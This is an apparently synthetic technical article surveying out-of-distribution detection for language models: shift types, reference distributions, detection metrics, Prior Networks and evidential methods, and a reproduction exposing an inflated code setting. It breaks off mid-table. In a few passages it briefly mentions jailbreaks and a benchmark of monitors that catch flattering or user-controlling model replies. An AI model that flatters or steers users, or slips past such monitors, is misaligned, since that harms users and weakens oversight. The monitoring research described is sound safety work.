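# Out-of-distribution detection for deployed language models

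## What makes an input out of distribution for a language model

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of identifying inputs that differ from a machine-learning model's training data or from the inputs its builders meant it to handle. A system that detects such an input can decline to answer, pass the input to a person, or save it for later training. Suppose a newspaper has trained a language model to summarise news articles, and somebody pastes in a recipe. The model will still write a fluent sentence or two, and a reader may have no way of knowing that the training data contained no recipes.

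A much smaller change, such as a different news publisher, can also cause a model to fail. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned a summariser on BBC News articles, which means they trained an existing model further on that narrower set of examples. They then gave it CNN articles in the same language and genre. A common failure was that the model returned "All images are copyrighted" as the summary.

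The *reference distribution* is the body of inputs used to judge whether a new input is familiar. An input is *in-distribution* (ID) if it comes from the reference distribution, and OOD if it comes from another one. For the BBC summariser, tomorrow's BBC article is ID and the recipe is OOD. A distribution describes how often a source produces each kind of input, and different sources can produce the same kind. News sites sometimes print recipes, for example. A detector works from one text, so it can only estimate which source produced it.

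Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) noticed that earlier work had never formally defined OOD data, and proposed a definition in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a benchmark for image classifiers. A distribution Q is OOD relative to a reference distribution P if, for every fraction below 1, some region of input-and-answer pairs holds more than that fraction of Q's probability and none of P's. A photograph of a car is OOD for a dataset of labelled animals because the pair "car photo, car label" never occurs in it.

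Defining OOD inputs as those with zero probability under P is too strict for text. If P gives every possible string some probability, nothing is OOD. In practice, people mean roughly "text that P would almost never produce", which requires choosing a threshold. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) show in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* why that choice is difficult. They brightened a set of test photographs in steps, and a classifier's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, then 55.2%, then 37.9%. Nothing in the photographs themselves determines which step takes them out of distribution.

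### Semantic and covariate shift, near and far

A *semantic shift* introduces a new topic, class or task. Arora, Huang and He (2021), in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, give the example of a flight-booking dialogue system that receives a request for meal vouchers. A *covariate shift* changes the form of the inputs but not the right answer. Formally, p(x) changes while p(y|x) stays fixed, where x is the input and y is the right answer. Their example, which they call "background shift", is a move from film reviews on IMDB to book reviews on GoodReads. Words like "best" and "beautifully" still signal praise, but "book" replaces "movie".

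Some changes of setting that look like covariate shift also change the correct answer. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022) gives the example of "it doesn't run", which is a complaint in a software review but a compliment in a mascara review.

Researchers disagree about whether covariate shift should count as OOD. According to the survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), most work reserves the term for semantic shift, while a minority wants to detect covariate shift too because accuracy often drops under it. Zhang and colleagues agree with the majority and count a blurry photograph of a dog as in-distribution because it still shows a dog. In *Large Language Models for Anomaly and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Xu and Ding (2024) use "OOD detection" for semantic shift and "anomaly detection" for covariate shift. The thesis *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025)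 still reports both usages of "OOD", so anyone comparing two detectors should check which one each paper adopts.

The measurements partly support both views. Arora and colleagues trained RoBERTa, an early pretrained text model, to judge the sentiment of short film reviews. It scored 93.8% on those reviews and 94.4% on Yelp reviews of businesses, so a detector that rejected the Yelp reviews would have discarded mostly correct answers. But after they trained the same kind of model to judge whether one sentence follows from another, its accuracy fell from 90.1% to 77.9% when the genre changed. Covariate shift may therefore be harmless, but one has to measure its effect to know.

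Semantic shift is harder to define for open-ended assistants because they have no fixed list of things they can do. The flight-booking system has such a list, and a request off it is a semantic shift more or less by definition. Arora and colleagues left inputs meant for an entirely different task out of their study, reasoning that users usually know what a system is for. That is sensible for a review classifier but much less so for a general chat assistant, where people can type anything. For such assistants, "semantic shift" has to mean a topic or task that the reference distribution lacks, and topics have less clear boundaries than classes.

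*Near OOD* inputs closely resemble the reference distribution, while *far OOD* inputs are plainly different from it. For the BBC summariser, Ren and colleagues treat articles from other news publishers as near OOD and forum threads and chat transcripts as far OOD. This sorting is not fully objective. For one large image collection, Zhang and colleagues found no clear way to sort datasets by meaning, so they called a dataset near OOD if detectors did badly on it. A text from a nominally separate domain can also share most of its vocabulary with the training data. Ren and colleagues tested a translation system on legal texts, which shared more of their individual words with the training data than any other test set did. None of their detectors separated the legal texts from the training domain noticeably better than chance.

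### Familiar compared with what?

Whether an input is OOD depends on the reference distribution, which therefore has to be specified first. An image classifier usually has one obvious candidate, the training set, but a deployed language model has at least three.

The first candidate for the reference distribution is the pretraining corpus, the huge and mostly undifferentiated collection of text from which the model learned language. The second is the post-training or fine-tuning data, a much smaller set of examples that taught the model to follow instructions, refuse some requests or do a particular job. The third is the range of inputs the deployment was designed to handle, which may not match any dataset.

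For example, a shop fine-tunes an assistant for English-speaking customers on English chats about products, orders and returns. A customer then asks it in Swahili whether a landlord may evict a tenant without notice.

| Reference distribution | The language | The topic | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining corpus (web text in many languages) | Probably present, in small amounts | Present | Probably ID, though rare |
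| Fine-tuning data (English shopping chats) | Absent: covariate shift | Absent: semantic shift | OOD on both counts |
| Intended inputs (shopping questions in English) | Outside: covariate shift | Outside: semantic shift | OOD on both counts |

An input's language can indicate part of its content. For example, a question in Swahili about eviction is likely to concern Kenyan or Tanzanian law.

The last two rows agree only because of how this shop built its assistant. If the shop had instead written instructions for a general-purpose model, the relevant post-training data would be the developer's, which may well include Swahili and legal questions. The input would then be ID for post-training but still OOD for the deployment. Conversely, if the shop starts selling gift cards after the fine-tuning, questions about them are ID for the deployment but OOD for post-training, because the fine-tuning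 data contains none.

Outsiders can seldom inspect a language model's pretraining corpus, so when they claim that a test falls outside it, they are often guessing. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*, which reviewed 619 experiments, calls this "assumed shift" and found that its share was growing, most likely because training corpora had become so large and were often closed. Xu and Ding also warn that the usual contrast between training and test data may not apply to pretrained models that people use without further training.

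A pretraining corpus also has a cut-off date. Lang, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Detection in NLP*, point out that new tasks keep appearing after that date, however large the corpus. Facts change as well. In an example from Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, a model trained before 2023 may favour Paris Saint-Germain over Inter Miami when asked which team Messi plays for. The question's wording is familiar, but its correct answer has changed. This is a shift in p(y|x), which a detector that scores only the question cannot detect.

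For safety work, there is a decent argument for using the post-training data as the reference distribution. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, concede that some of the failures in their benchmark, MOOD, probably occur somewhere in pretraining text. But they argue that models learn which behaviour is acceptable mostly in post-training, so a failure missing from that stage should count as out of distribution. Their experiments partly support this. Classifiers that they trained on a restricted set of safe and unsafe conversations often missed the kinds of failure they had held out, whatever the underlying models had learned in pretraining. For a shop that wants its assistant to stick to shopping, the intended inputs are the better choice. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* likewise argues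 that the target application should define the distribution.

### Errors, hallucinations, harm and attacks

An OOD flag indicates that an input is unfamiliar. People often want it to indicate something else, but each of the usual candidates can be absent from unfamiliar inputs and present in familiar ones.

The sentiment classifier above was right on 94.4% of the OOD Yelp reviews and wrong on 6.2% of the film reviews from its own distribution. Because OOD inputs and errors don't always coincide, Guérin and colleagues argue that a safety monitor should catch the model's errors, and that OOD detection is only a stand-in for this. They add that researchers might as well measure errors directly, since they have labelled test sets. This seems right for classifiers, but it is harder to apply to a language model in open-ended use, where checking an answer can take an expert an hour and most requests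 have no label. Guérin and colleagues do have one case where being OOD guarantees an error, which is an image classifier shown a class missing from its list of answers. That case is weaker for language models, because they can write any answer and are sometimes right about things nobody trained them for.

Yang and colleagues describe hallucination as stating incorrect "facts" with high confidence. This can happen on familiar inputs, such as when a model invents a reference for an essay on a topic that is common in its training data. An OOD input also doesn't always lead to a hallucination. When the shopping assistant tells its Swahili-speaking customer that it can only help with orders, the input is OOD but the reply contains nothing false.

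Whether a request is harmful is separate from whether it is OOD. One MOOD test set holds 784 unsafe conversations from the same distribution as the training data. Another holds 500 harmless conversations that are OOD because the researchers machine-translated them into Swahili.

*Adversarial inputs* are inputs that someone altered or designed to make the model fail. Guérin and colleagues distinguish them from covariate shift by their malicious intent. *p-DkNN* (2022), a paper on a detector for image classifiers, notes that adversarial examples can lie so close to ordinary ones that a person still labels them correctly. In text, an attacker might flip the model's verdict on a film review by replacing one word with a synonym. The lentil soup recipe is far OOD but not adversarial, because it involves no malicious intent.

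### Unusual prompts and unusual responses

So far, "input" has meant the prompt a user sends, but a language model's response can also be out of distribution, even when the prompt is not. Feng and colleagues separate the two cases. In their OOD-prompt test sets, the prompts differ markedly from the training data. One set contains jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. In their OOD-response sets, the prompts come from the same distribution as the training prompts, but the final replies are out of distribution. For example, an ordinary request for advice might get an extremely flattering answer, or one that tries to control what the user does next.

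A detector that checks only prompts will miss every case of the second kind, because the prompt contains nothing to detect, though it can run before the model writes anything. One that checks the response can run only after the model has written at least some of it, but can catch failures like the BBC summariser's "All images are copyrighted", which a person would recognise as odd without looking at the article.

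### From a text to a score, and from a score to a grade

A detector needs numbers, and a language model produces several kinds in the course of its work. The model reads and writes text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. At each position it computes one number for every token in the vocabulary, and these numbers, the *logits*, are higher for likelier continuations. The *softmax* turns logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the sum of the results, so that they add up to 1. On the way to the logits the model computes a *hidden representation* of each token, a long vector of internal activations, and averaging these vectors gives a hidden representation of the whole text. (A classifier works the same way at the end, with one logit per class.)

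A detector uses some of these numbers to compute an *OOD score* S(x) for an input x, and flags the input when S(x) reaches a threshold λ. Here a higher score means a more unusual input. Arora and colleagues instead flag an input when its score falls *below* the threshold, so their scores must be reversed before any comparison.

At a given threshold, a detector's *recall* is the share of target inputs that it flags, and its *false positive rate* is the share of in-distribution inputs that it flags by mistake. The target inputs are usually the OOD ones, but Feng and colleagues look for unsafe conversations and measure recall on those. Lowering the threshold can raise either rate but never reduce it, so reporting one without the other is not very informative.

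*AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not require a threshold. It equals the probability that a random OOD input scores higher than a random ID one, with ties counting half. Suppose four ID inputs have scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and two OOD inputs have scores of 3.5 and 5. The OOD score of 5 is higher than all four ID scores, and the 3.5 is higher than three of them. Seven of the eight pairs are therefore in the right order, so the AUROC is 7/8, or 0.875. A detector that guessed at random would average 0.5, and a perfect one would get 1.

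An AUROC depends heavily on which OOD inputs the tester chose. One score that Ren and colleagues tried on the BBC summariser reached an AUROC of 0.999 against chat transcripts but 0.828 against articles from CNN and the Daily Mail.

AUROC also averages over thresholds that nobody would use. Suppose two detectors give the same four ID scores as before, but one scores the two OOD inputs 2.5 and 5, while the other scores them 3.4 and 3.6. Both rank six of the eight ID-OOD pairs correctly, so both have an AUROC of 0.75. If the operator can tolerate no false alarms, the threshold has to be above 4, and the first detector catches one OOD input while the second catches none.

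Many papers therefore also report the *false positive rate at 95% recall*, which is the share of ID inputs the detector flags when its threshold is low enough to catch 95% of the OOD inputs. In the first example, the OOD scores are 3.5 and 5, so reaching 95% means catching both, and the threshold drops to 3.5. The detector then also flags the ID input with score 4, which is one of four ID inputs, so the rate is 25%. Feng and colleagues instead fix the false positive rate at 1% of safe, in-distribution conversations and report the recall. This is closer to the situation of someone running a service where most of the traffic is ordinary and every false alarm takes up a reviewer's time.

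## Telling data, distributional and model uncertainty apart

A model should be uncertain about inputs unlike anything in its training data, which makes uncertainty a natural candidate for an OOD score, but models are also uncertain about many familiar inputs. Suppose the shop also runs a small classifier that sorts customer messages into "orders", "products" and "returns". The message "Where is the replacement for the kettle I sent back?" could go under orders or returns, so a good classifier splits its probability between them. The Swahili question about eviction fits none of the three labels, and the classifier may split its probability there too. Somebody who looks only at the probabilities can't tell which message is unfamiliar.

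In *Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks*, Malinin and Gales (2018) split the uncertainty in a classifier's prediction into data, distributional and model uncertainty, and trained a network to output the distributional part directly.

### Three terms in one prediction

Malinin and Gales write the probability of label y for input x, after training on data D, as

P(y | x, D) = ∫∫ p(y | μ) p(μ | x, θ) p(θ | D) dμ dθ

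Here θ stands for the model's parameters, and μ is a list of class probabilities, one per label, that add up to 1. The integrals average over all possible values of both.

The term p(y | μ) represents the *data uncertainty*. If half of all messages like the kettle one belong under orders and half under returns, then μ is (0.5, 0, 0.5). Even someone who knew μ exactly could expect to classify only half of these messages correctly, and more training data wouldn't change that.

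The term p(μ | x, θ) represents *distributional uncertainty*, which is doubt about which class probabilities apply to this input. For the kettle message, a model trained on hundreds of similar messages can have a narrow distribution around (0.5, 0, 0.5). For the Swahili message, it should have a wide distribution, because nothing in its training supports one μ over another.

The term p(θ | D) represents the *model uncertainty*. Many parameter settings fit the training data about equally well, and this term gives the plausibility of each. It narrows as the training data grows. Uncertainty about the parameters also affects the other two terms, since a different θ gives a different distribution over μ.

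Hardly anyone computes the whole expression. An *ensemble*, several models trained for the same task, leaves out the middle term. Each member produces a single μ, so any spread comes from differences in θ. Malinin and Gales's *Prior Network* keeps the middle term and leaves out the last one, because it has a single set of parameters and outputs a distribution over μ.

### Entropy and mutual information

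Malinin and Gales quantify this with *entropy*, which measures how spread out a set of probabilities is. For probabilities μ₁ to μ_K, it is H(μ) = −Σ μ_c ln μ_c. Entropy is 0 when one label has all the probability and reaches its maximum, ln K, when all K labels are equally likely. With three labels, the maximum is ln 3, or about 1.099.

Given a spread of possible μs, one can compute two different entropies. *Total entropy* is the entropy of the average μ, so it covers every source of doubt about the label. *Expected entropy* is the average of the entropies of the separate μs, and it estimates the data uncertainty. The difference between them is the *mutual information*:

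mutual information = H(average μ) − average of H(μ)

The mutual information is how much one would expect to learn about the label by finding out the correct μ. It is zero if all the candidate μs are identical, because there is then nothing to find out.

A Prior Network usually represents its spread of μs with a *Dirichlet distribution*, a standard distribution over lists of probabilities. It has one positive parameter α_c for each label. The average probability of a label is α_c/α₀, where α₀ is the sum of all the parameters, and the distribution gets narrower as α₀ grows. For three labels, every possible μ is equally likely when the parameters are (1, 1, 1), while nearly all the μs lie close to one third for each label when they are (100, 100, 100).

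The Dirichlet distributions with parameters (1, 1, 1) and (100, 100, 100) both predict one third per label, so both have a total entropy of 1.099. Mutual information is the total entropy minus the expected entropy. When all three parameters equal a whole number a, the expected entropy is the sum of the fractions 1/(a+1), 1/(a+2) and so on up to 1/(3a). For (1, 1, 1) this is 1/2 + 1/3 = 0.833, which leaves a mutual information of about 0.265. For (100, 100, 100) it is 1/101 + 1/102 + … + 1/300 = 1.095, which leaves about 0.003.

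The same arithmetic works for an ensemble. If two members give (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), their average is (0.5, 0.5), with a total entropy of 0.693. Each member has an entropy of 0.325, so the mutual information is 0.368. If both members give (0.5, 0.5), the total entropy is still 0.693 but the mutual information is zero. The table shows these cases and one more, with each figure rounded separately.

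| Spread of predictions | Total entropy | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dirichlet (1, 1, 1) | 1.099 | 0.833 | 0.265 |
| Dirichlet (100, 100, 100) | 1.099 | 1.095 | 0.003 |
| Members at (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 |
| Both members at (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| Both members at (0.99, 0.01) | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0 |

The formula is the same wherever the spread in the μs comes from. Malinin and Gales interpret the result as model uncertainty when the μs come from an ensemble, and as distributional uncertainty when they come from a Prior Network's single output.

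### When the members agree on something unfamiliar

The last row of the table is the hard case for ensembles. Suppose a tenant writes to the shop by mistake and asks, "Can my landlord return to the flat while I am away?" Every member of an ensemble may have learned that "return" strongly indicates the label "returns", and may give it a probability of 0.99. Total entropy and mutual information are then both close to zero, although the message is clearly OOD. Adding members doesn't help if they all learned the same shortcut.

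An ensemble therefore detects OOD inputs only if its members agree near the training data and disagree away from it. Malinin and Gales argue that nobody knows how to guarantee this for networks with tens of millions of parameters, and their results on photographs support them. They trained classifiers on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and used pictures of house numbers as the OOD inputs. Mutual information from a *dropout ensemble*, which is one network run many times with random units switched off, reached an AUROC of 83.7 out of 100, while the entropy of a single network reached 90.8. When they trained on the house numbers and tested on photographs of objects, the ensemble's mutual information did better, scoring 97.1 against 94.2 for the single network's entropy.

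### Training a Prior Network

The alternative is to train the network to be unsure about OOD inputs. Ordinary classifier training doesn't do this. Suppose the network's outputs set each Dirichlet parameter α_c to e raised to the power of that label's logit. The average probability α_c/α₀ is then the softmax. Multiplying all the α_c by a thousand leaves every probability unchanged, so ordinary training, which depends only on the probabilities, doesn't push α₀ to be large for one input and small for another.

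Malinin and Gales therefore give the network a target Dirichlet for each training input. For an ID input the target is sharp and sits near the right label. With three labels, a total of 100 and 1% of the probability reserved for each wrong label, it would be (98, 1, 1). For an OOD input the target is the flat (1, 1, 1). The loss is

average over ID inputs of KL(sharp target ‖ output) + average over OOD inputs of KL(flat target ‖ output)

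where KL is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. The total α₀ of the sharp target is a setting that the researcher chooses. Malinin and Gales used 1,000 for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and 100 for CIFAR-10.

The second half of the loss needs OOD training examples. For MNIST, Malinin and Gales generated them with a simple statistical model, tuned to produce images near the edge of the real data. For CIFAR-10, they used CIFAR-100, a similar set of photographs of other kinds of objects.

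### What the image tests found

On CIFAR-10, the Prior Network detected OOD images better than either baseline. The most informative test used TinyImageNet as the OOD data because, like CIFAR-10, it consists of photographs of objects. The Prior Network scored 94.6 on this test, against 88.7 for a single network's entropy and 86.9 for the dropout ensemble's mutual information. The comparison somewhat favors the Prior Network, which had trained on CIFAR-100 as an example of OOD data, while the baselines had trained on no OOD images.

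The Prior Network's 94.6 comes from *differential entropy*, the entropy of the Dirichlet. It is highest when the Dirichlet is flat, and it can be negative. It is about −0.69 for parameters (1, 1, 1) and −4.52 for (100, 100, 100). On CIFAR-10 this measure beat the Prior Network's ordinary entropy by at most 0.3 points, probably because the ten classes are easy to tell apart, which leaves little data uncertainty to confuse with distributional uncertainty.

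Malinin and Gales created more data uncertainty by adding heavy random noise to MNIST during both training and testing. The pixel values ran from −1 to 1 and the noise had a standard deviation of 3, so it largely obscured the digits. The OOD images were handwritten characters from other alphabets. When a standard network's entropy was used to detect them, the AUROC fell from 98.8 to 58.4 because the noisy digits were nearly as ambiguous as the OOD characters. With the Prior Network's differential entropy, it fell only from 100.0 to 99.8. This is the paper's best evidence that one can separate data uncertainty from distributional uncertainty in practice.

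In the same experiment, the Prior Network's mutual information, which is also supposed to measure distributional uncertainty, fell to 22.3. This is far below chance, so it usually ranked the noisy digits as more unusual than the OOD characters.

A small calculation suggests why. With two labels and an ID input so noisy that both labels are equally likely to be right, the training target is (99, 1) half the time and (1, 99) the other half. The single Dirichlet with the lowest average loss has both parameters near 0.21. Parameters below 1 push the μs to the extremes, so this Dirichlet consists mostly of near-certain predictions for one label or the other. Because those predictions contradict each other, the mutual information is about 0.46, while the flat (1, 1) target for OOD inputs has a mutual information of only 0.19. Differential entropy still correctly ranks the flat target above the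 noisy input, at 0 and about −1.9 respectively.

The network was supposed to give an ambiguous input a sharp Dirichlet in the middle, but the loss doesn't reward this. In a 2019 follow-up paper, Malinin and Gales swapped the two distributions inside the KL divergence. With this change, the best Dirichlet for the noisy input is (50, 50), which is sharp and in the middle. Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024) report in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* that the swapped version also performs better.

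Differential entropy was good at finding OOD images but worse than the probability of the top label at finding the network's mistakes. On clean MNIST, it detected wrong answers with an AUROC of 92.9, compared with 99.0 for the top label's probability. This fits Guérin and colleagues' point that errors and OOD inputs are different targets, so catching both may require two scores.

### Is distributional uncertainty a separate kind?

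Many researchers recognise only two kinds of uncertainty, *aleatoric* (from the data) and *epistemic* (from lack of knowledge). Malinin and Gales acknowledge that the usual Bayesian treatment, which averages over plausible parameters, counts distributional mismatch as part of model uncertainty. They separate the two largely for practical reasons. Different causes call for different responses, such as gathering training data from the unfamiliar source. It is also hard to make an ensemble disagree on the right inputs.

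A more principled argument for separating distributional from model uncertainty is that model uncertainty can be low even far from the training data. Suppose the model is a straight line and all the training inputs lie between 0 and 1. Enough data determines the line's slope and height almost exactly, so even the prediction at 100 has almost no model uncertainty, although there is no training data near it. A person would call the input at 100 unfamiliar, but averaging over straight lines can't show that.

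A Bayesian can reply that the mistake was to consider only straight lines. In a richer family of curves, many would fit the data between 0 and 1 but diverge beyond that range, and their spread at 100 would be ordinary model uncertainty. The dispute then depends on whether the candidate models include ones that match on familiar inputs and differ on unfamiliar ones.

Shen and colleagues take the Bayesian side and ask what would make a stated distributional uncertainty correct. A stated model uncertainty is correct if it matches the spread of predictions across models trained on different samples, which researchers can estimate by retraining. Once a researcher fixes a single θ, no such spread remains for p(μ | x, θ) to match, so the researcher has to invent a target, as with the 100 and the 1,000 above. Shen and colleagues conclude that distributional uncertainty is ill-defined without model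 uncertainty.

This seems right as a definition, but it doesn't help the ensemble in the landlord example. Shen and colleagues state that their account assumes models come to agree on ID data and keep disagreeing on OOD data. If every retrained classifier labels the landlord's visit "returns", then even a well-defined epistemic uncertainty is close to zero there. A Prior Network could do better, but only if it had learned something relevant from its OOD training examples.

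### The need for OOD examples

The most common practical complaint about Prior Networks is that they depend on OOD examples. Malinin and Gales used stand-ins because, they say, the true OOD distribution is unknown and samples from it are unavailable. Other small images are a reasonable stand-in for a digit classifier, but it is much less clear what to collect for a shop's AI assistant, which receives anything a customer can type.

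*Evidential deep learning* is the wider family of methods that train one network to output a distribution over class probabilities. Most later methods in the family use no OOD examples in training. The loss in the 2018 version by Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir rewards *evidence* for the right label, which raises that label's Dirichlet parameter α, and pulls the other labels' parameters towards their values in a flat Dirichlet. Unfamiliar inputs are supposed to produce little evidence, but the loss doesn't ensure this because it is computed only on training inputs.

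Charpentier, Zügner and Günnemann addressed this in 2020 by making the evidence depend on an estimate of how common similar inputs were in training. As *Credal and Interval Deep Evidential Classifications* (2025) explains, unusual inputs get low probability under this estimate and therefore low counts, so the Dirichlet parameters fall back to (1, 1, …, 1) without any training on OOD examples.

Shen and colleagues tested both remedies, training on OOD examples and estimating density, against a plain method that does neither. They used CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 as the ID data, with four OOD sets for each, and found no clear advantage for either remedy. Training on OOD examples was sensitive to the choice of network architecture, and the density estimates could fail even with a moderate number of dimensions. The weakness in density estimation is discouraging for language models, whose hidden representations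 typically have thousands of dimensions.

The objection is weaker than it looks if the aim is only to detect OOD inputs, since leaving out the OOD examples reduced performance only slightly in these tests. It is stronger if the aim is to separate the kinds of uncertainty. Davies, Cerutti and colleagues (2023), in *Knowledge from Uncertainty in Evidential Deep Learning*, compared Sensoy's method with Prior Networks. They concluded that Sensoy's method mixes data and epistemic uncertainty, and that the difference between the two methods is due to whether OOD examples appear in training. In some of their tests, most strongly with language models, the uncertainty value helped predict an input's class, which a pure measure of unfamiliarity shouldn't do.

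### An uncertainty that the loss decides

The most serious objection to evidential methods is theoretical. Shen and colleagues showed that several evidential losses which looked quite different are equivalent, or special cases of one general loss. They then worked out which Dirichlet a perfectly trained network would produce. With the usual flat starting point, its parameters are

α_c = 1 + p(c | x)/λ

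where p(c | x) is the true probability of label c, and λ is the strength of the pull towards the flat Dirichlet, which the researcher sets before training.

The amount of training data doesn't appear in this formula. For a familiar input whose true label probabilities are 0.7 and 0.3, the network should output (71, 31) when λ = 0.01, which has a mutual information of about 0.005. When λ = 0.1, it should output (8, 4), which has a mutual information of about 0.040. Raising λ tenfold makes the reported uncertainty eight times larger, though the evidence about the input is the same. Epistemic uncertainty should shrink towards zero as familiar data accumulates, but λ fixes this quantity however much data there is. When Shen and colleagues trained networks on larger and larger samples, accuracy rose while the reported epistemic uncertainty hardly changed.

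In *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024) reach the same conclusion about a broader class of methods, including those that predict quantities and counts. They argue that a method said to model epistemic uncertainty should estimate a *reference distribution* of predictions, a statistical term unrelated to the reference distribution of familiar inputs. They find that evidential methods don't do this.

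Jürgens and colleagues point out that OOD detection needs only *relative* uncertainty, so multiplying every score by eight leaves the AUROC unchanged. Shen and colleagues agree that evidential methods can work as detectors. On their reading, an evidential network learns a large α₀ for ID inputs, and sometimes a small one for OOD inputs, which is close to training a classifier to have a good energy score. Consistent with this, detection improved in their CIFAR-10 experiments as they lowered λ and so demanded more evidence on ID inputs.

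I think the critics' case against the label "epistemic uncertainty" is convincing but doesn't show that the detectors fail. It does remove the main reason to expect them to work on new kinds of OOD input. The formula above covers only ID inputs. Without OOD examples in training, the network has no target for OOD inputs, and the evidence it outputs for them depends on how it happens to extrapolate.

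Shen and colleagues propose fixing this by putting the model uncertainty back. They trained several networks on random subsets of the data, then trained one evidential network to reproduce the spread of their predictions. This *distillation* did about as well at OOD detection as any method they tested, with the clearest gains on CIFAR-100, and its epistemic uncertainty fell as the amount of training data grew, as it should. The drawback is that all the extra networks must be trained first.

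Defenders of evidential methods have since offered several responses. *Variational Inference for Evidential Deep Learning* (2026) derives the standard rule that α is evidence plus one from a probabilistic argument, and presents this as vindicating the original design. The derivation explains the "plus one", but it doesn't obviously answer Shen and colleagues, whose result already covered an earlier loss with a similar derivation. *Density-Informed Pseudo-Counts for Calibrated Evidential Deep Learning* (2026) addresses the problem more directly by clarifying the role of λ and letting data density inform the evidence counts. In *Evidential Transformation Network*, Chun and colleagues (2026) convert already trained models into evidential ones and concede that the benefits are mostly empirical.

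### Evidential fine-tuning of language models

Evidential methods are attractive for language models because they need only one run of the model per input. They also need a fixed list of labels, so most work on language models uses multiple-choice questions, with the answer letters as labels. Researchers have also applied evidential methods to graphs that change over time, as in *Evidential Spectrum-Aware Contrastive Learning for OOD Detection in Dynamic Graphs* (2025).

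*Calibrating LLMs with Information-Theoretic Evidential Deep Learning* (Li, Rügamer and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters this way. The model produces a logit for each answer letter. The softplus function turns each logit into a positive amount of evidence, and adding one gives the α for that letter. The OOD score is the *vacuity*, K/α₀, where K is the number of possible answers. If a question with four options has evidence of 6 for A and almost none for the others, α is (7, 1, 1, 1). The model gives A a probability of 0.7, and the vacuity is 4/10, or 0.4.

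Li and colleagues were mainly worried about overconfidence. The standard loss holds down the evidence for wrong answers but lets evidence for the right one grow without limit. Their method, IB-EDL, adds random noise to the logits and penalises large ones. They report much better calibration (the model's probabilities more closely match how often it is right), with about the same accuracy and less than 2% extra computation.

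They also reported strong OOD detection. With Llama3-8B fine-tuned on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, the vacuity AUROCs were between 0.85 and 0.95 on other question sets. McNamara (2026), in *Rethinking Vacuity for OOD Detection in Evidential Deep Learning*, tried to reproduce these figures and found that much of the apparent success came from a wrong setting. The released code set the number of options per question to five for two of the OOD sets, ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge, although 99.5% of their questions have four. It correctly used four for OpenBookQA.

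The effect is easy to see in the example. Add a fifth option with no evidence, and the vacuity goes from 4/10 to 5/11, or 0.45. If this happens to every OOD question and to no ID question, the OOD scores rise for a reason that has nothing to do with their content. McNamara reran the released code with both settings:

| OOD questions | Standard method, 5 OOD options | Standard method, 4 options throughout | IB-EDL, 5 OOD options | IB-EDL, 4 options throughout |
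|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (science) | 0.855 | 0.546 | 0.961 | 0.596 |
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 0.866 | 0.601 | 0.967 | 0.670 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.873 | 0.650 | 0.941 | 0.597 |
| MMLU mathematics | 0.951 | 0.918 | 0.979 | 0.865 |

CommonsenseQA questions have five options, so McNamara had to drop those whose answer was E. Part of the change in that row may come from the different set of questions. The mathematics questions have four options, and McNamara scored them with five only to see what would happen.

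The corrected figures for the ARC sets are not much better than chance. But a detector may not need to flag these sets, because they are school science questions like the training data and so are near OOD at most. Mathematics is further from the training data, and the corrected AUROCs there, 0.918 and 0.865, are respectable. The inflated figures obscured this difference by making all four sets look easy to detect.

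The standard method also beats IB-EDL on mathematics, and the gap widened to 0.898 against 0.723 in McNamara's own reimplementation. This may be because IB-EDL penalises large evidence, while Shen and colleagues found with images that detection improves when ID inputs receive very large evidence. A change that makes a model better calibrated could therefore make it worse at detection. McNamara ran each method only once per implementation, so the result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

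The wrong setting had passed from one research group's code to another's. McNamara traced it to an earlier project and found it again in C-LoRA, a 2025 method. The error doesn't invalidate the rankings within each paper, because every method there had the same advantage. McNamara found the same pattern with Qwen3.5-9B-Base, a 2026 model, so the inflation isn't specific to Llama3-8B.

Nemani, Srijith and Kuśmierczyk (2025), in *Toward Efficient Uncertainty in LLMs through Evidential Knowledge Distillation*, use a method close to the fix that Shen and colleagues recommend. Their "teacher" is a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model that classifies each text many times, with either differently worded prompts or slightly different parameters. They train a copy of the model, the "student", to output a Dirichlet distribution in one run that matches the spread of the teacher's answers. The student was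 11 to 36 times faster than the many-prompt teacher, and they report that it roughly matched its teachers on both ID and OOD data.

McNamara also questions the OOD part of this. One test gave a model trained on reviews with two labels questions from a dataset with ten. Entropy can reach only 0.693 with two labels but 2.303 with ten, so a difference in scores may reflect the number of labels rather than the unfamiliarity of the text. Another problem is that Nemani and colleagues train the student on the teacher's answers to ordinary training texts, so the student's training includes no examples of how the teacher's answers spread out on unfamiliar texts.

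## Scoring an input from output probabilities

Evidential methods need a specially trained network, but an ordinary model already computes logits and probabilities for every input, and a few lines of code can turn them into an OOD score. The table lists five such scores, all written so that a higher value means a more unusual input. In the formulas, f_c is a classifier's logit for label c, and p_c is the softmax probability of that label. The *loss* ℓ_t is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that a language model assigns to token t, given the tokens before it.

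| Score | Formula | Runs on | Training data | Cost per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
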